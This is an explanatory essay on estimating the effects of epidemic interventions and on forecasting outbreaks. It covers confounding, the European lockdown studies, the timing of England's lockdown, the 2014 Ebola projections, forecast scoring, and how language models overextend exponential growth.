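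In a hypothetical set of 100 cities, half have 100 infections this week and half have 1,000. Over the next week, infections multiply by 2.7 in cities without a control measure and stay constant in cities with the measure. Governments impose it in 80% of the cities with 1,000 infections and 20% of the cities with 100.

| Policy | Small outbreaks | Large outbreaks | Simple average | Reweighted average |
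|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | 10 cities with 100 infections | 40 cities with 1,000 | 820 | 550 |
| No measure | 40 cities with 270 infections | 10 cities with 2,700 | 756 | 1,485 |

The simple averages suggest that the measure raised infections by 8%, although it actually cut them by 63%.

The last column uses the g-formula, which Robins introduced in 1986. It takes the average result for each size of outbreak separately, then weights the sizes by how common they were before governments made their decisions. Writing y for this week's infections, a for the policy and Y for next week's infections, the two averages are

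simple average = Σ E(Y | y, a) × P(y | a)

g-formula = Σ E(Y | y, a) × P(y)

The simple average uses the outbreak sizes in cities that chose policy a, which are a biased sample. Over many weeks, the g-formula amounts to a simulation in which the analyst fixes a sequence of policies, draws each week's infections from their distribution given everything that has happened so far, and averages the final results over many runs.

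Zhang and Crawford measured the bias in a simulated SIR epidemic with random noise. The population was one million, with 200 people infected at the start, an R0 of 2 and an infectious period of seven days. Once total infections passed a threshold, the government imposed a measure that multiplied contacts by about 0.8. Zhang and Crawford varied the threshold from 5% to 30% of the population. They wanted to know how many people would be infected by day 100 without the measure.

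Simulating the epidemic without the measure gave the true answer, that more than 75% of the population would be infected. Averaging only the runs in which the government, following its rule, never acted gave 10% at most. This estimate is too low because any run with many early infections triggers the measure and drops out of the no-measure group, leaving only epidemics that stayed small by chance. An analyst who used those runs as the comparison would greatly underestimate what the measure prevented. Lowering the threshold for triggering the measure made the bias worse.

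The size of this bias is specific to the simulation, in which the noise was very large. On the first day, its standard deviation was about three times the expected number of new infections. With less noise, hardly any epidemic with an R0 of 2 would stay below the threshold for 100 days. The strength of the measure does not affect the result, because the comparison includes only runs in which the measure never began.

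An SIR fit avoids part of the problem because it compares new infections with the number of people already infectious. In the 100 cities, it would correctly find growth of 2.7 times without the measure and none with it. Zhang and Crawford accept that such a model can in theory be a special case of the g-formula if its compartments include everything that influences both policy and later infections. They add that researchers rarely discuss whether this is true.

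The model doesn't account for fear. If rising deaths lead the government to order a closure and also frighten residents into staying home, the fit attributes both effects to the closure. This makes the closure look more effective than it was, the opposite of the bias in the simulation.

Another method, the marginal structural model, weights each place by the inverse of its chance of getting the policy it got. In the example, each of the ten cities with a large outbreak and no measure would count five times, because only one in five cities with large outbreaks had no measure. This also gives 1,485. But the analyst has to know what drove the policy decisions, and data on public fear are much scarcer than data on cases.

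### The European lockdown estimate

Even if infections and fear were fully accounted for, the effects of measures introduced close together would be hard to separate. Suppose the example city closes schools on day 55 and workplaces on day 60, and each closure removes 30% of the original transmission. From day 60, the number of infectious people is the same as if transmission had been cut by 60% all at once on day 57.5. An analyst who assumes a reporting delay that is 2.5 days too short would date the whole change to day 60 and attribute it to the workplace closures.

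Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, tried to separate measures by pooling 11 countries, all of which introduced their interventions between 2 and 29 March 2020. They worked backwards from deaths up to 4 May to estimate infections, and let the reproduction number change only on the dates of interventions:

Rt = R0 × exp(−a₁x₁ − a₂x₂ − … − b·x_last)

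Each x is 0 before a measure begins and 1 afterwards. The effects a₁, a₂ and so on are the same in every country. The last measure introduced also has an extra effect, b, which can differ between countries.

Flaxman and colleagues estimated that the average reproduction number fell from about 3.8 to 0.66. They attributed nearly all of this drop to lockdown, which they estimated reduced the number by 81% (95% interval 75% to 87%). They considered the effects of the other measures impossible to identify because the measures were introduced so close together.

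Critics re-ran the published code and concluded that the lockdown effect was not identifiable either. Their main evidence was Sweden, the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown. The model estimated that Sweden's last measure, a ban on public events, cut transmission by 71%, but that the same kind of ban cut it by less than 2% in the other ten countries. The model could not reproduce the fall in Swedish deaths without the extra term for the last measure.

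The critics then changed which Swedish measure came last by making small changes to how the measures were coded. The events ban could date from 12 March, when Sweden prohibited gatherings of more than 500 people, or from 29 March, when the limit fell to 50. Moving upper secondary schools and universities online could count as closing schools or not. Each time, the model attributed most of the fall in transmission to the last measure. The narrow interval for lockdown does not reflect this sensitivity, because it is calculated on the assumption that the model's form is correct.

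The critics did not dispute that the measures together had reduced transmission. Flaxman and colleagues had defended their findings by reporting that lockdown still had a large effect in every country when they let its effect vary freely between countries. But that version of the model still allowed transmission to change only when a government acted, so it could not detect a decline that began between measures.

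Flaxman and colleagues' best-known figure, 3.1 million deaths averted by 4 May, comes from comparing the fitted epidemic with one in which the reproduction number stays at its starting value, so it doesn't depend on which measure caused the reduction. They call this comparison illustrative and say that people would have changed their behaviour even without government orders, which would make 3.1 million too high. They also note that overwhelmed hospitals would have raised the death rate, which would make it too low.

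Sweden gives some idea of how wrong a projection of deaths without a lockdown can be. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2020 study from Imperial College London projected about 35,000 first-wave deaths there if the whole population practised social distancing without a full lockdown. Sweden had fewer than 6,000. This is one country, and the scenario was only the closest available match to what Swedes did.

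### Comparing more countries

*Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections* (Banholzer, van Weenen and colleagues, 2021) uses reported cases from 20 Western countries that introduced seven measures in different orders. Data from a country that banned gatherings two weeks before closing schools can help separate the effects of the two measures, but data from a country that did both on the same day can't. In the paper's model, each measure multiplies new infections by a fixed factor, phased in over three days. Where regions acted at different times, the effect is weighted by the share of the population covered.

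| Measure | Estimated reduction in new infections | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 people | 37% | 21% to 50% |
| Closing venues such as shops and bars | 18% | −4% to 40% |
| Closing schools | 17% | −2% to 36% |
| Closing borders | 10% | −2% to 21% |
| Ban on smaller gatherings | 9% | −4% to 23% |
| Stay-at-home order | 4% | −6% to 17% |
| Work-from-home order | 1% | −8% to 12% |
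| All seven | 67% | 64% to 71% |

The combined effect of the measures is much more certain than most of their separate effects. Among the separate effects, only the one for banning large gatherings has an interval that excludes zero. Banholzer and colleagues suggest that this is because governments tended to introduce that ban further apart in time from other measures.

Banholzer and colleagues estimated a 4% effect for stay-at-home orders, far below the earlier study's 81% for lockdown. They explain that "lockdown" in the earlier study covered several measures that they had separated, including venue closures and bans on small gatherings, and that their own lockdown effect would also be large if they combined these measures. The difference in definitions explains only part of the gap, because combining their estimates multiplicatively for stay-at-home orders, venue closures and bans on small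 gatherings gives a reduction of 28%, or 55% with the ban on large gatherings included.

The 4% is also the effect of adding a stay-at-home order to closed venues and a ban on gatherings. Every order in the data came with those measures, so the estimate doesn't show what an order would do alone.

Banholzer and colleagues swapped data and models between their study and a similar one by Brauner and colleagues. The four combinations of model and data gave reductions of 38%, 23%, 17% and 7% for school closures. Stay-at-home orders ranked last or second to last in all four. Overall, the choice of countries and the definitions of measures mattered more than the details of the models, so an analyst should vary the coding of the measures as well as the statistical assumptions.

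Using data from more countries doesn't remove the problem of voluntary behaviour. The model attributes every change in transmission to the seven measures, and Banholzer and colleagues warn that this would wrongly include the effects of growing public awareness. If people across Europe became more careful in the same week that their governments banned large events, the estimate of 37% would include the effect of that caution.

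### Starting a week earlier

After an epidemic, people often ask how many lives an earlier intervention would have saved. At a growth rate of 0.14 per day, infections multiply by about 2.7 (e^0.98) in seven days. In the version of the example city where the closure cuts transmission by 75%, closing on day 53 instead of day 60 therefore reduces total infections from 20,000 to 7,500.

That calculation assumes nobody changes their behaviour before the closure. In the next table, people reduce transmission by various amounts from day 53, and the closure then brings the total reduction to 75%.

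| Cut in transmission before the closure | Growth per day, days 53–60 | Infections if closed on day 60 | Infections if closed on day 53 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 20,000 | 7,500 | 62% |
| 30% | 0.077 | 13,400 | 7,500 | 44% |
| 67% | 0 | 8,300 | 7,500 | 10% |

The benefit of closing a week earlier depends on how fast infections would have grown during that week. The growth rate from the start of the outbreak applies only if nothing had changed by then.

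England's mandatory lockdown began on 23 March 2020, a week after the government introduced advisory restrictions. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. BBC News reports in *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* that this was a 48% reduction and that the modelling was done in 2021.

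The source is almost certainly *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock and colleagues, 2021). Knock and colleagues fitted a transmission model to data from England's seven health service regions and found that locking down a week earlier could have roughly halved mortality. ITV News' *Covid* (2021) reported their result as 23,000 lives saved. The Inquiry's announcement gives no interval, but the uncertainty was considerable. In an earlier version of the analysis, locking down a week earlier reduced estimated first-wave deaths from 36,700 to 15,700 (95% interval 8,900 to 26,800).

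Other models produce different estimates. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* estimates that acting a week earlier in England would have reduced confirmed cases by 74% and deaths by about 34,000 by 1 June. Adam reports in *Counting the Lives Saved by Lockdowns—and Lost to Slow Action* that Columbia University modellers estimated that social distancing a week earlier could have prevented 36,000 of 65,300 deaths in the United States.

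If acting earlier just removes seven days of growth, each percentage reduction implies a growth rate for those days. For example, a 48% reduction implies a rate of ln(1/0.52)/7, or about 0.09 per day.

| Estimate | What starts a week earlier | Reduction | Implied growth per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock and colleagues, England | Mandatory lockdown | 48% of deaths | 0.09 |
| Columbia University, United States | Social distancing measures | 55% of deaths | 0.11 |
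| *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing*, England | Voluntary distancing and lockdown | 74% of cases | 0.19 |

The two English estimates probably differ partly because they remove different weeks of growth. One moves only the lockdown earlier, which removes the week of 16–23 March, when people had already been advised to avoid contact. The other also moves the voluntary distancing, which removes a week of faster growth from before that advice. The same study's estimate for acting two weeks earlier, 93% fewer cases, also implies growth of 0.19 per day, so its results depend almost entirely on that rate.

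All these calculations assume that people would have obeyed an earlier order just as well. The science writer Tom Chivers repeats the objection that they might have been less frightened a week earlier. He still thinks an earlier lockdown would almost certainly have saved lives, but considers estimates of around 30,000 far too confident.

### Whether infections were already falling

Wood and colleagues question whether infections were still growing when lockdowns began. They point out that governments lock down as a last resort, while reported cases and deaths are rising, and that every wave eventually declines. Cases and deaths will therefore rise before a lockdown and fall after it whether or not the lockdown caused the decline. Because reports lag behind infections, rising deaths on the day of a lockdown don't show that earlier measures had failed.

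One study used deconvolution to work back from daily deaths to the dates of fatal infections, assuming that the logarithm of the daily number of those infections followed a smooth curve. Across ten European countries, infections peaked at the same time as a full lockdown began only for Belgium's first lockdown and Italy's second. In every other wave, infections peaked before a lockdown or declined without one. Before the first lockdown, the reproduction number was clearly below 1 only in England, Italy and the Netherlands, and was typically around 1 elsewhere.

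Wood and colleagues claim that most waves of infection would have started to decline without a stay-at-home order, but they don't conclude that lockdowns had no effect. Their curves are consistent with lockdowns making infections fall faster, and Sweden and Switzerland had broader waves with several smaller peaks when they stayed open.

Deaths give only a blurred picture of when infections peaked, because the delay from infection to death varies widely. In the distribution Wood and colleagues used, the median delay is 23 days, and 95% of delays are between 9 and 59 days. Fitting a smooth curve can also make a sudden drop appear to start earlier than it did, as happens with smooth estimates of Rt. Wood and colleagues report that simulations with a sudden collapse in infections did not undermine their timing estimates.

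Wood and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on deaths. In REACT-2, a survey of randomly chosen English residents, people with antibodies reported when their symptoms had begun. Shifting those dates back by the average incubation period gives a peak in infections slightly earlier than the one estimated from deaths. Some respondents probably mistook another winter illness for COVID-19, but Wood and colleagues judge that too few did so to explain the decline before lockdown.

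Knock and colleagues had instead found that infections grew until the eve of lockdown. Wood and colleagues attribute this result to the model's assumptions. The model let contact rates change slope at only 12 dates, chosen to match government actions. They argue that this is too rigid, because the average reproduction number should dip after a lockdown and then partly recover. The virus runs out of people to infect in locked-down households, so a growing share of the remaining transmission is among key workers. When they replaced the 12 dates with a flexible curve and reset several rates to published values, infections peaked before lockdown. A flexible version of the Flaxman model gave the same result for England.

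By contrast, *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* uses case data from other countries and finds that the reproduction number was significantly above 1 before lockdown in 15 of 19 European countries. Expanding testing could have inflated some of these estimates. The reproduction number may also have been below 1 before lockdown in countries such as Austria and Switzerland, where the estimate fell below 1 very soon after lockdown. The two sets of results are closest where Wood and colleagues find a reproduction number near 1, since an error of a few days in the assumed delays could move that estimate above or below 1.

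In *The Spectator*, Wood called Imperial's claim of about 20,000 avoidable deaths "rather questionable" on these grounds. More recently, GB News reported that the academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson had accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as fact. The Inquiry rejects the criticism that governments were wrong to lock down on 23 March, saying that growing transmission would otherwise have caused an unacceptable loss of life. But it accepts that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if restrictions had begun before 16 March.

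The figure of 23,000 can be correct only if infections grew by an average of roughly 9% a day between 16 and 23 March. If infections peaked during that week, average growth was much lower, and the benefit of an earlier lockdown would have been closer to the 10% in the example than to 48%. A difference of only a few days in the estimated date of the peak can therefore change the estimated number of lives saved several-fold.

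Neither answer shows how many people would have died over the whole pandemic. BBC News notes that the Inquiry doesn't suggest the overall toll would have been lower. A smaller first wave leaves more people susceptible, and Wood and colleagues see signs of larger second waves in Portugal, Denmark and Switzerland, so some of the deaths avoided by July might have happened the following winter instead.

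## Forecasting when transmission may change

A forecast describes what will happen, including the effects of anything governments and the public do, while a scenario describes what would happen under a stated condition, such as unchanged transmission. In the example city, the number of infectious people rises from 4,450 on day 60 to about 84,000 on day 81 if transmission stays the same, or to about 6,000 if it immediately falls by 60%. Both calculations are valid scenarios, but a forecast also requires a judgment of how likely the cut is.

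The ten-day reporting delay makes the near future easier to forecast. Daily reports are the same on both paths until day 70, but by day 81 they are about 1,090 on one and 109 on the other. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* notes that epidemic forecasts usually lose accuracy quickly beyond a month, partly because contact rates can change within that time.

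### The 2014 Ebola projection

In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a scenario that many people took for a forecast. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) used a spreadsheet model of Liberia and Sierra Leone in which patients in treatment units infected fewer people than patients at home without effective isolation. In the model, if trends continued, the two countries would have about 8,000 cases by 30 September and 550,000 by 20 January 2015. Multiplying by 2.5 to allow for unreported cases raised the January figure to 1.4 million.

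The epidemic ended with about 28,600 recorded cases, including those in Guinea, which the projection left out. The projection of 550,000 cases was 19 times that total. This is a fairer comparison than the usual one with 1.4 million, which includes unreported cases.

People disagree about whether this was a failed forecast. International Business Times' *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014) had "1.4 Million Cases Predicted By January" in its headline, but also reported that the CDC's director was optimistic this would not happen. KFF's *Measuring the Impact of Ebola* (2014) called the figure the model's worst case, which isn't right either, because transmission could have increased. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014) explained that the researchers had assumed unchanged conditions, and described the estimates as "a warning and a call to action".

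Meltzer and colleagues supported the CDC's reading in the original paper, writing that the higher projections would become very unlikely once governments carried out the measures they had just announced. In another scenario from the same model, about 70% of patients were in treatment units or otherwise safely isolated by late December, and the epidemic was almost over by 20 January. Meltzer and colleagues also estimated that daily cases would peak at 1,335 if the expansion of treatment units started on 23 September, and at 4,178 if it started 30 days later.

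A scenario doesn't fail just because its condition didn't hold, but we can fairly ask whether the model described growth well while conditions were still the same. Over about two weeks it did, projecting 2,618 cases in Liberia for 9 September, when the count was 2,407, and 1,505 in Sierra Leone for 13 September, when the count was 1,620.

The better criticism is that the projection ran almost five months beyond the last data, when the paper itself suggests that three months might be a more appropriate limit. Over that long a period, the case count was highly uncertain even within the scenario. Meltzer and colleagues put the doubling time in Liberia at 15–20 days. Starting from their 6,000 Liberian cases on 30 September, a doubling time of 20 days gives about 290,000 cases by 20 January, and a doubling time of 15 days gives more than a million. They presented the figures with and without unreported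 cases as the range of uncertainty, but that range omits the uncertainty in the doubling time.

The low final count doesn't show how many cases the international response prevented, because communities also changed their burial practices. *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia* describes a model designed to include such changes by letting the rates of hospital admission, health worker infection and safe burial vary over time.

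*Modeling the impact of interventions on an epidemic of Ebola*, another 2014 study, forecast a worsening epidemic with no sign of a peak by 31 December. It also concluded that better contact tracing and infection control would not be enough to halt the epidemic. Because this conclusion accounted for interventions, it is harder to defend as a mere scenario, and the epidemic's later decline is better evidence against it, though the real response also included other measures.

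### Combining possible paths

To turn scenarios into a forecast, an analyst has to give each one a probability. Suppose the example city's government is considering a closure on day 60, and the analyst judges the possibilities as follows:

| Change in transmission on day 60 | Probability | Infectious on day 81 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 84,000 |
| 30% cut | 25% | 22,400 |
| 60% cut | 55% | 6,000 |

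The growth rates are also uncertain, say by 0.01 per day either way. The analyst can combine both kinds of uncertainty by simulation:

1. Choose one of the three paths at random, using the stated probabilities.
2. Draw a growth rate from the range for that path.
3. Run the model to day 81 and record the number infectious.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the percentiles of the results.

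The median forecast is about 7,000 infectious people, with a 95% interval from about 5,000 to 95,000. There is a 20% chance of more than 50,000, which is useful to someone deciding whether to open a temporary hospital.

An analyst who extended the best-fit curve would instead report 84,000, with a 95% interval from 68,000 to 104,000. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in the growth rate before day 60. It would be right if transmission were certain to stay the same, but the analyst thinks there is an 80% chance it will change.

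The wide interval also obscures the fact that hardly any of the simulated results lie between 30,000 and 65,000. Showing the separate paths as well would reveal this gap. Averaging them into one curve would be worse than showing only the interval, because the average on day 81 is about 26,000, which none of the three paths produces.

The same choice arises when several teams forecast the same epidemic. *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health* compares two ways of combining their forecasts. A linear pool mixes the probability distributions, as in the simulation above. The other method takes the mean or median of the teams' values at each percentile. This can work well when the teams broadly agree about the future and differ in their details. But if one team expects a lockdown and another doesn't, averaging percentiles can put most of the probability on an outcome that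 both consider unlikely.

*Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* (Moss, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear pool that the Australian government used from 2020. Each team supplied 2,000 simulated paths of daily cases for the next 28 days, and the combined forecast gave each team equal weight. Victoria planned to ease restrictions once its 14-day average fell below certain levels, so the forecasters calculated the share of paths that met each target by each date. They also began drawing a few individual paths over the shaded intervals, because readers had been mistaking the edges of the intervals for possible epidemic curves.

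The probabilities in the table are judgements, and fitting the model to early case counts cannot provide them. The analyst can base them on announced policy, surveys of behaviour and how people reacted in earlier outbreaks. Publishing the result for each path separately lets readers substitute their own probabilities. The cut in transmission could also take any value in a range, such as 0% to 70%.

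New data soon make some paths much less likely. On day 75, the unchanged path predicts about 470 reports and the path with the 60% cut predicts about 100. Unless testing has changed too, a few days of counts near either number would be strong evidence for that path.

### Predicting the peak

The date of the peak is especially hard to forecast because it depends on whether measures are just strong enough to stop growth. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, showed this with an SIR model in which susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. While few people have been infected, confinement lowers the reproduction number from R0 towards R0 × p/(p + q). If that value is below 1, the number of infectious people peaks after

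t = 1/(p + q) × ln[βq / (γ(p + q) − βp)]

days of confinement. If it is above 1, growth slows for a while and then continues at a lower rate, until enough people have become immune.

Close to the boundary between the two cases, the denominator in the brackets approaches zero and the peak moves far into the future. For Spain, Castro and colleagues estimated β at about 0.425, γ at 0.021 and q at 0.062 per day. With these values, small differences in the rate at which people leave confinement have large effects:

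| Share leaving confinement per day (p) | Days from confinement to peak |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 54 |
| 0.2% | 62 |
| 0.3% | 87 |
| 0.4% | No peak from confinement |

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spain's active cases from 1 to 29 March 2020. Schools had closed on 11 March, and the curve was already bending downwards. The model fitted the data well, but the 95% interval of its forecast included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. Only 26% of the parameter sets consistent with the data led to a peak through confinement. A bend in the curve is therefore weak evidence that an epidemic is coming under control, because it can appear whether the curve later flattens or keeps growing exponentially.

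Active cases in Spain peaked around 18 April. The 26% estimate applied to the measures in force until 29 March, and Spain closed all non-essential businesses the next day, so the peak doesn't make it a bad estimate. Castro and colleagues argue that the low probability of a peak justified the stricter measures.

Even after the peak, it remained uncertain when the epidemic would end. With data up to 9 May, estimates of when active cases would fall below 1,000 spanned about three months. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the forecast.

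Castro and colleagues also fitted noise-free data generated by their own model, and the possible future paths still spread widely, so the uncertainty didn't come only from poor data. However, the fit gave only a 3% chance that infections would come under control, and in the simulated epidemic they never did. Early data can sometimes show whether a peak is likely, even when they can't show how large the epidemic will become.

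Purely statistical forecasts have a different problem with peaks, because many of them extend recent growth and have no reason to turn downwards. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, offer a correction that they call epimodulation. It borrows the susceptible-depletion term from the SIR model and multiplies each forecast by a factor that shrinks as forecast cases accumulate:

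adjusted forecast = original forecast × e^(−θ × cumulative forecast)

Suppose the original forecast for the next four weeks is 100, 200, 400 and 800 hospital admissions, and θ is 0.001. The cumulative totals are 100, 300, 700 and 1,500, so the factors are 0.90, 0.74, 0.50 and 0.22. The adjusted forecast is 90, 148, 199 and 179, with a peak in the third week. Any θ above zero makes a growing forecast peak eventually, though not always within the forecast period.

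The method chooses θ by repeating past forecasts and finding the value that would have made them most accurate. Gibson and colleagues tested it on hospital admissions in US states and territories, using three common statistical methods:

| Disease | Average reduction in error | Reduction during the largest wave |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, October 2020 – September 2023 | 10% | 21% |
| Influenza, January 2022 – May 2023 | 20% | 26% |

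For COVID-19, epimodulation improved four-week forecasts by 11–15%. It improved one-week forecasts by at most 6%, and made one of the three methods slightly worse at that range. It also reduced the error of the main US COVID-19 forecast, which combined many teams' models, by 5% overall and 10% before and during peaks.

The correction would do little in the first weeks of a new outbreak. In a simulated epidemic, the estimate of θ stayed at zero until growth in the first wave began to slow, so until then the adjusted forecast was the same as the original. Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on earlier waves. It also can't predict when a government will act, because θ reflects how quickly past growth turned to decline, whatever the cause.

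### Scoring a forecast

The score for a probabilistic forecast should account for all its probabilities. The simplest check is interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals. Over many forecasts, 95% intervals should contain about 95% of outcomes. Coverage of 80% means the forecaster was overconfident, while coverage near 100% suggests the intervals were too wide. In *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), for example, 99.6% of influenza data fell inside the 95% intervals.

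Coverage alone is easy to satisfy, because an interval from zero to the whole population always contains the outcome. The interval score therefore adds a penalty for width. For a 95% interval, it is

width + 40 × (distance by which the outcome missed the interval)

where 40 is 2/0.05 and lower scores are better. If the example city has 6,000 infectious people on day 81, the narrow interval of 68,000 to 104,000 scores 36,000 + 40 × 62,000, or about 2.5 million. The interval of 5,000 to 95,000 from the combined forecast scores 90,000. If transmission stays the same and 84,000 people are infectious, the narrow interval wins, but only by 36,000 to 90,000. The weighted interval score, which many forecasting projects use, averages such scores over a range of intervals and includes the error of the median.

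The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole distribution. Writing F(x) for the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, and y for the actual outcome,

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

where 1[x ≥ y] is 1 for x at or above the outcome and 0 below it. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is simply the absolute error. Otherwise it equals the average distance between the forecast's possible values and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two values drawn from the forecast.

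The next table shows the CRPS of three forecasts for the example city, leaving out uncertainty in the growth rates. The last column averages the scores, weighted by the probabilities of 55%, 25% and 20%.

| Forecast | Outcome 6,000 | Outcome 22,400 | Outcome 84,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84,000 for certain | 78,000 | 61,600 | 0 | 58,300 |
| 6,000 for certain | 0 | 16,400 | 78,000 | 19,700 |
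| All three, with their probabilities | 5,800 | 7,400 | 44,400 | 13,900 |

The combined forecast never gets a perfect score, but it has the best average score. In general, forecasters get the best expected CRPS by giving the probabilities they actually believe. This holds only on average, so a single outcome is a poor test. If transmission happened to stay the same, the best-fit curve would look like the better forecast.

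The ordinary CRPS is in the same units as the data, so large outbreaks dominate the average. Forecasting 20,000 cases when 10,000 occur is penalized 100 times as heavily as forecasting 200 when 100 occur. Applying the score to ln(cases + 1) makes the two errors count almost equally. Moss and colleagues used this log-scale version for Australia, where the average score rose from 0.18 in the first week of the forecast to 0.50 in the fourth. For a forecast consisting of one number, those scores would correspond to errors by factors of about 1.2 and 1.65.

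The ordinary score emphasises the peak, when hospitals are under most pressure, while the log-scale score gives more weight to whether the forecast predicted the early growth. Neither scale is always better, and reporting both can show whether a method's advantage comes mainly from a few large outbreaks.

### Forecast hubs and turning points

Forecast hubs collect predictions from many teams in a common format, combine them and compare them with later data. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) examines three seasons of FluSight, the CDC's influenza hub. It compares the hub's standard forecast, which is the median of the teams' predictions at each percentile, with a baseline that repeats the latest weekly count and adds a range based on past week-to-week changes. The table gives the results for national hospital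 admissions.

| Season | Outcomes inside 50% interval | Outcomes inside 95% interval | Weighted interval score compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 58% | 81% | 30% lower |
| 2023–24 | 44% | 91% | 26% lower |
| 2024–25 | 70% | 92% | 44% lower |

The 95% intervals were too narrow in all three seasons. However, the first season's result comes from only 14 weekly rounds, so a few bad weeks could account for much of the shortfall in coverage. Beating the baseline is a useful minimum standard, because a complicated model that fails to beat it forecasts no better than the latest count.

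Frutos and colleagues also tried giving more weight to teams that had recently done well, but recent success is a poor guide when the epidemic is about to change direction. At least one such method beat the simple median each season, though the best method changed from season to season. A weighted median based on the previous six weeks had a 9% lower score than the simple median in 2023–24 and an 8% higher one in 2024–25, a season with several peaks and rapid changes.

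Averages over a whole season hide how forecasts perform near a peak. Moss and colleagues scored Australian forecasts separately around each peak. Forecasts made two to four weeks before a peak were more often too low, and those made within a week of it tended to be too high. During the first Omicron wave, the forecasts consistently predicted the peak about two weeks later than it occurred. Vaccines protected less well against Omicron than some of the models assumed, and testing and school holidays were also affecting the case counts.

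Other recent evaluations found similar difficulties. In *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, influenza admissions were hardest to predict around the peak in late December, although the 90% intervals contained close to 90% of observations. The New Zealand COVID-19 forecasts were slow to reflect the rise at the start of the 2025 season. *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data* reports its worst CRPS values in March–May 2020 and during the Omicron wave. The high Omicron values are partly due to very high case counts, since the CRPS was not on a log scale.

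Scoring only the weeks around actual peaks would reward a forecaster who predicted an imminent peak every week, even though those predictions would do badly in all the other weeks. Results for turning points should therefore appear next to the results for the whole period.

Forecasters can sometimes anticipate a change in the case trend if they have information beyond the case counts. In mid-June 2022, reported cases were falling across Australia. Genetic data then showed that the BA.5 variant was spreading faster than its predecessors, and the forecasters added this advantage to their models. The new forecasts predicted a rise in every state and territory before reported cases began to increase, and cases peaked again in July. In the example city, forecasters could use a government announcement or a survey of contacts in the same way.

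### Language models and exponential growth

Researchers have begun to use large language models for epidemic forecasting, and a recent experiment suggests that their forecasts can be wrong in the same way as a best-fit curve. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, generated 50 epidemics from an SIR model with R0 between 1.5 and 4. An intervention cut transmission by 30–70% at some point between days 70 and 149. They gave each language model the first 60 daily counts as unlabelled numbers and asked for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the count up to 210 days later.

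More capable models, as measured by an index of general benchmark results, tended to give worse forecasts. Across 27 models, the rank correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.62 (95% interval −0.83 to −0.26). For series that grew linearly before a similar drop, the correlation was +0.61, so the drop alone did not cause the worse forecasts. The more capable models detected the exponential growth and raised their upper percentiles to follow it, but their lower percentiles hardly moved.

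Merrill and colleagues' settings suggest that immunity often stopped growth in these epidemics before the intervention, although they attribute the end of growth to the intervention. With every parameter in the middle of its range and a population of one million, new infections peak around day 70 because susceptible people run out, about 40 days before the average intervention. The language models could not have inferred this, because they were not given the population size or told that the numbers described an epidemic. The experiment shows what happens when forecasters extend exponential growth too far, but it is a less direct test of how they handle interventions.

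Real data gave similar results:

| Data | Furthest forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | 210 days | −0.54 |
| US measles, 1,339 state seasons, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |

The COVID-19 series were chosen because their growth was known to have stopped. The measles data are a fairer sample because they include every season with adequate records, regardless of severity. More capable models forecast measles better at two weeks, with a correlation of +0.64, but worse at longer range.

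For influenza, the correlation was +0.14 in modern US surveillance data and +0.22 in historical epidemics, and neither differed significantly from zero. Merrill and colleagues had expected no clear relationship, because influenza grows less explosively before it peaks, which leaves less room for overshooting. The historical test included only seven models, so it adds little evidence.

Telling the language models what the numbers represented helped in some cases. Naming the country and start date of each COVID-19 series raised the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. But this may have let the models draw on what they had learned about the actual pandemic, which they couldn't do in a new outbreak. The measles test avoided that problem by adding only a sentence identifying the series as a communicable disease. The correlation rose from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks, but only from −0.49 to −0.39 at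 12 weeks. A general warning that the trend might not continue didn't help with COVID-19.

Most tests of language models as forecasters would have missed the problem because they only score predictions of whether a value will pass some threshold. They often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Suppose two forecasts for the example city both give a 90% chance of more than 50,000 infectious people, and the actual number is 6,000. Both get a Brier score of 0.81, even if one forecast's 90th percentile is 100,000 and the other's is 100 million. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, so the forecast with the higher 90th percentile gets a far worse score.

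In the measles data, Merrill and colleagues calculated both scores from the same forecasts at 16 weeks. The correlation with capability was −0.40 for the CRPS but positive for the Brier score at all nine thresholds. Those thresholds ran from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes, so none was high enough to expose the largest overshoots.

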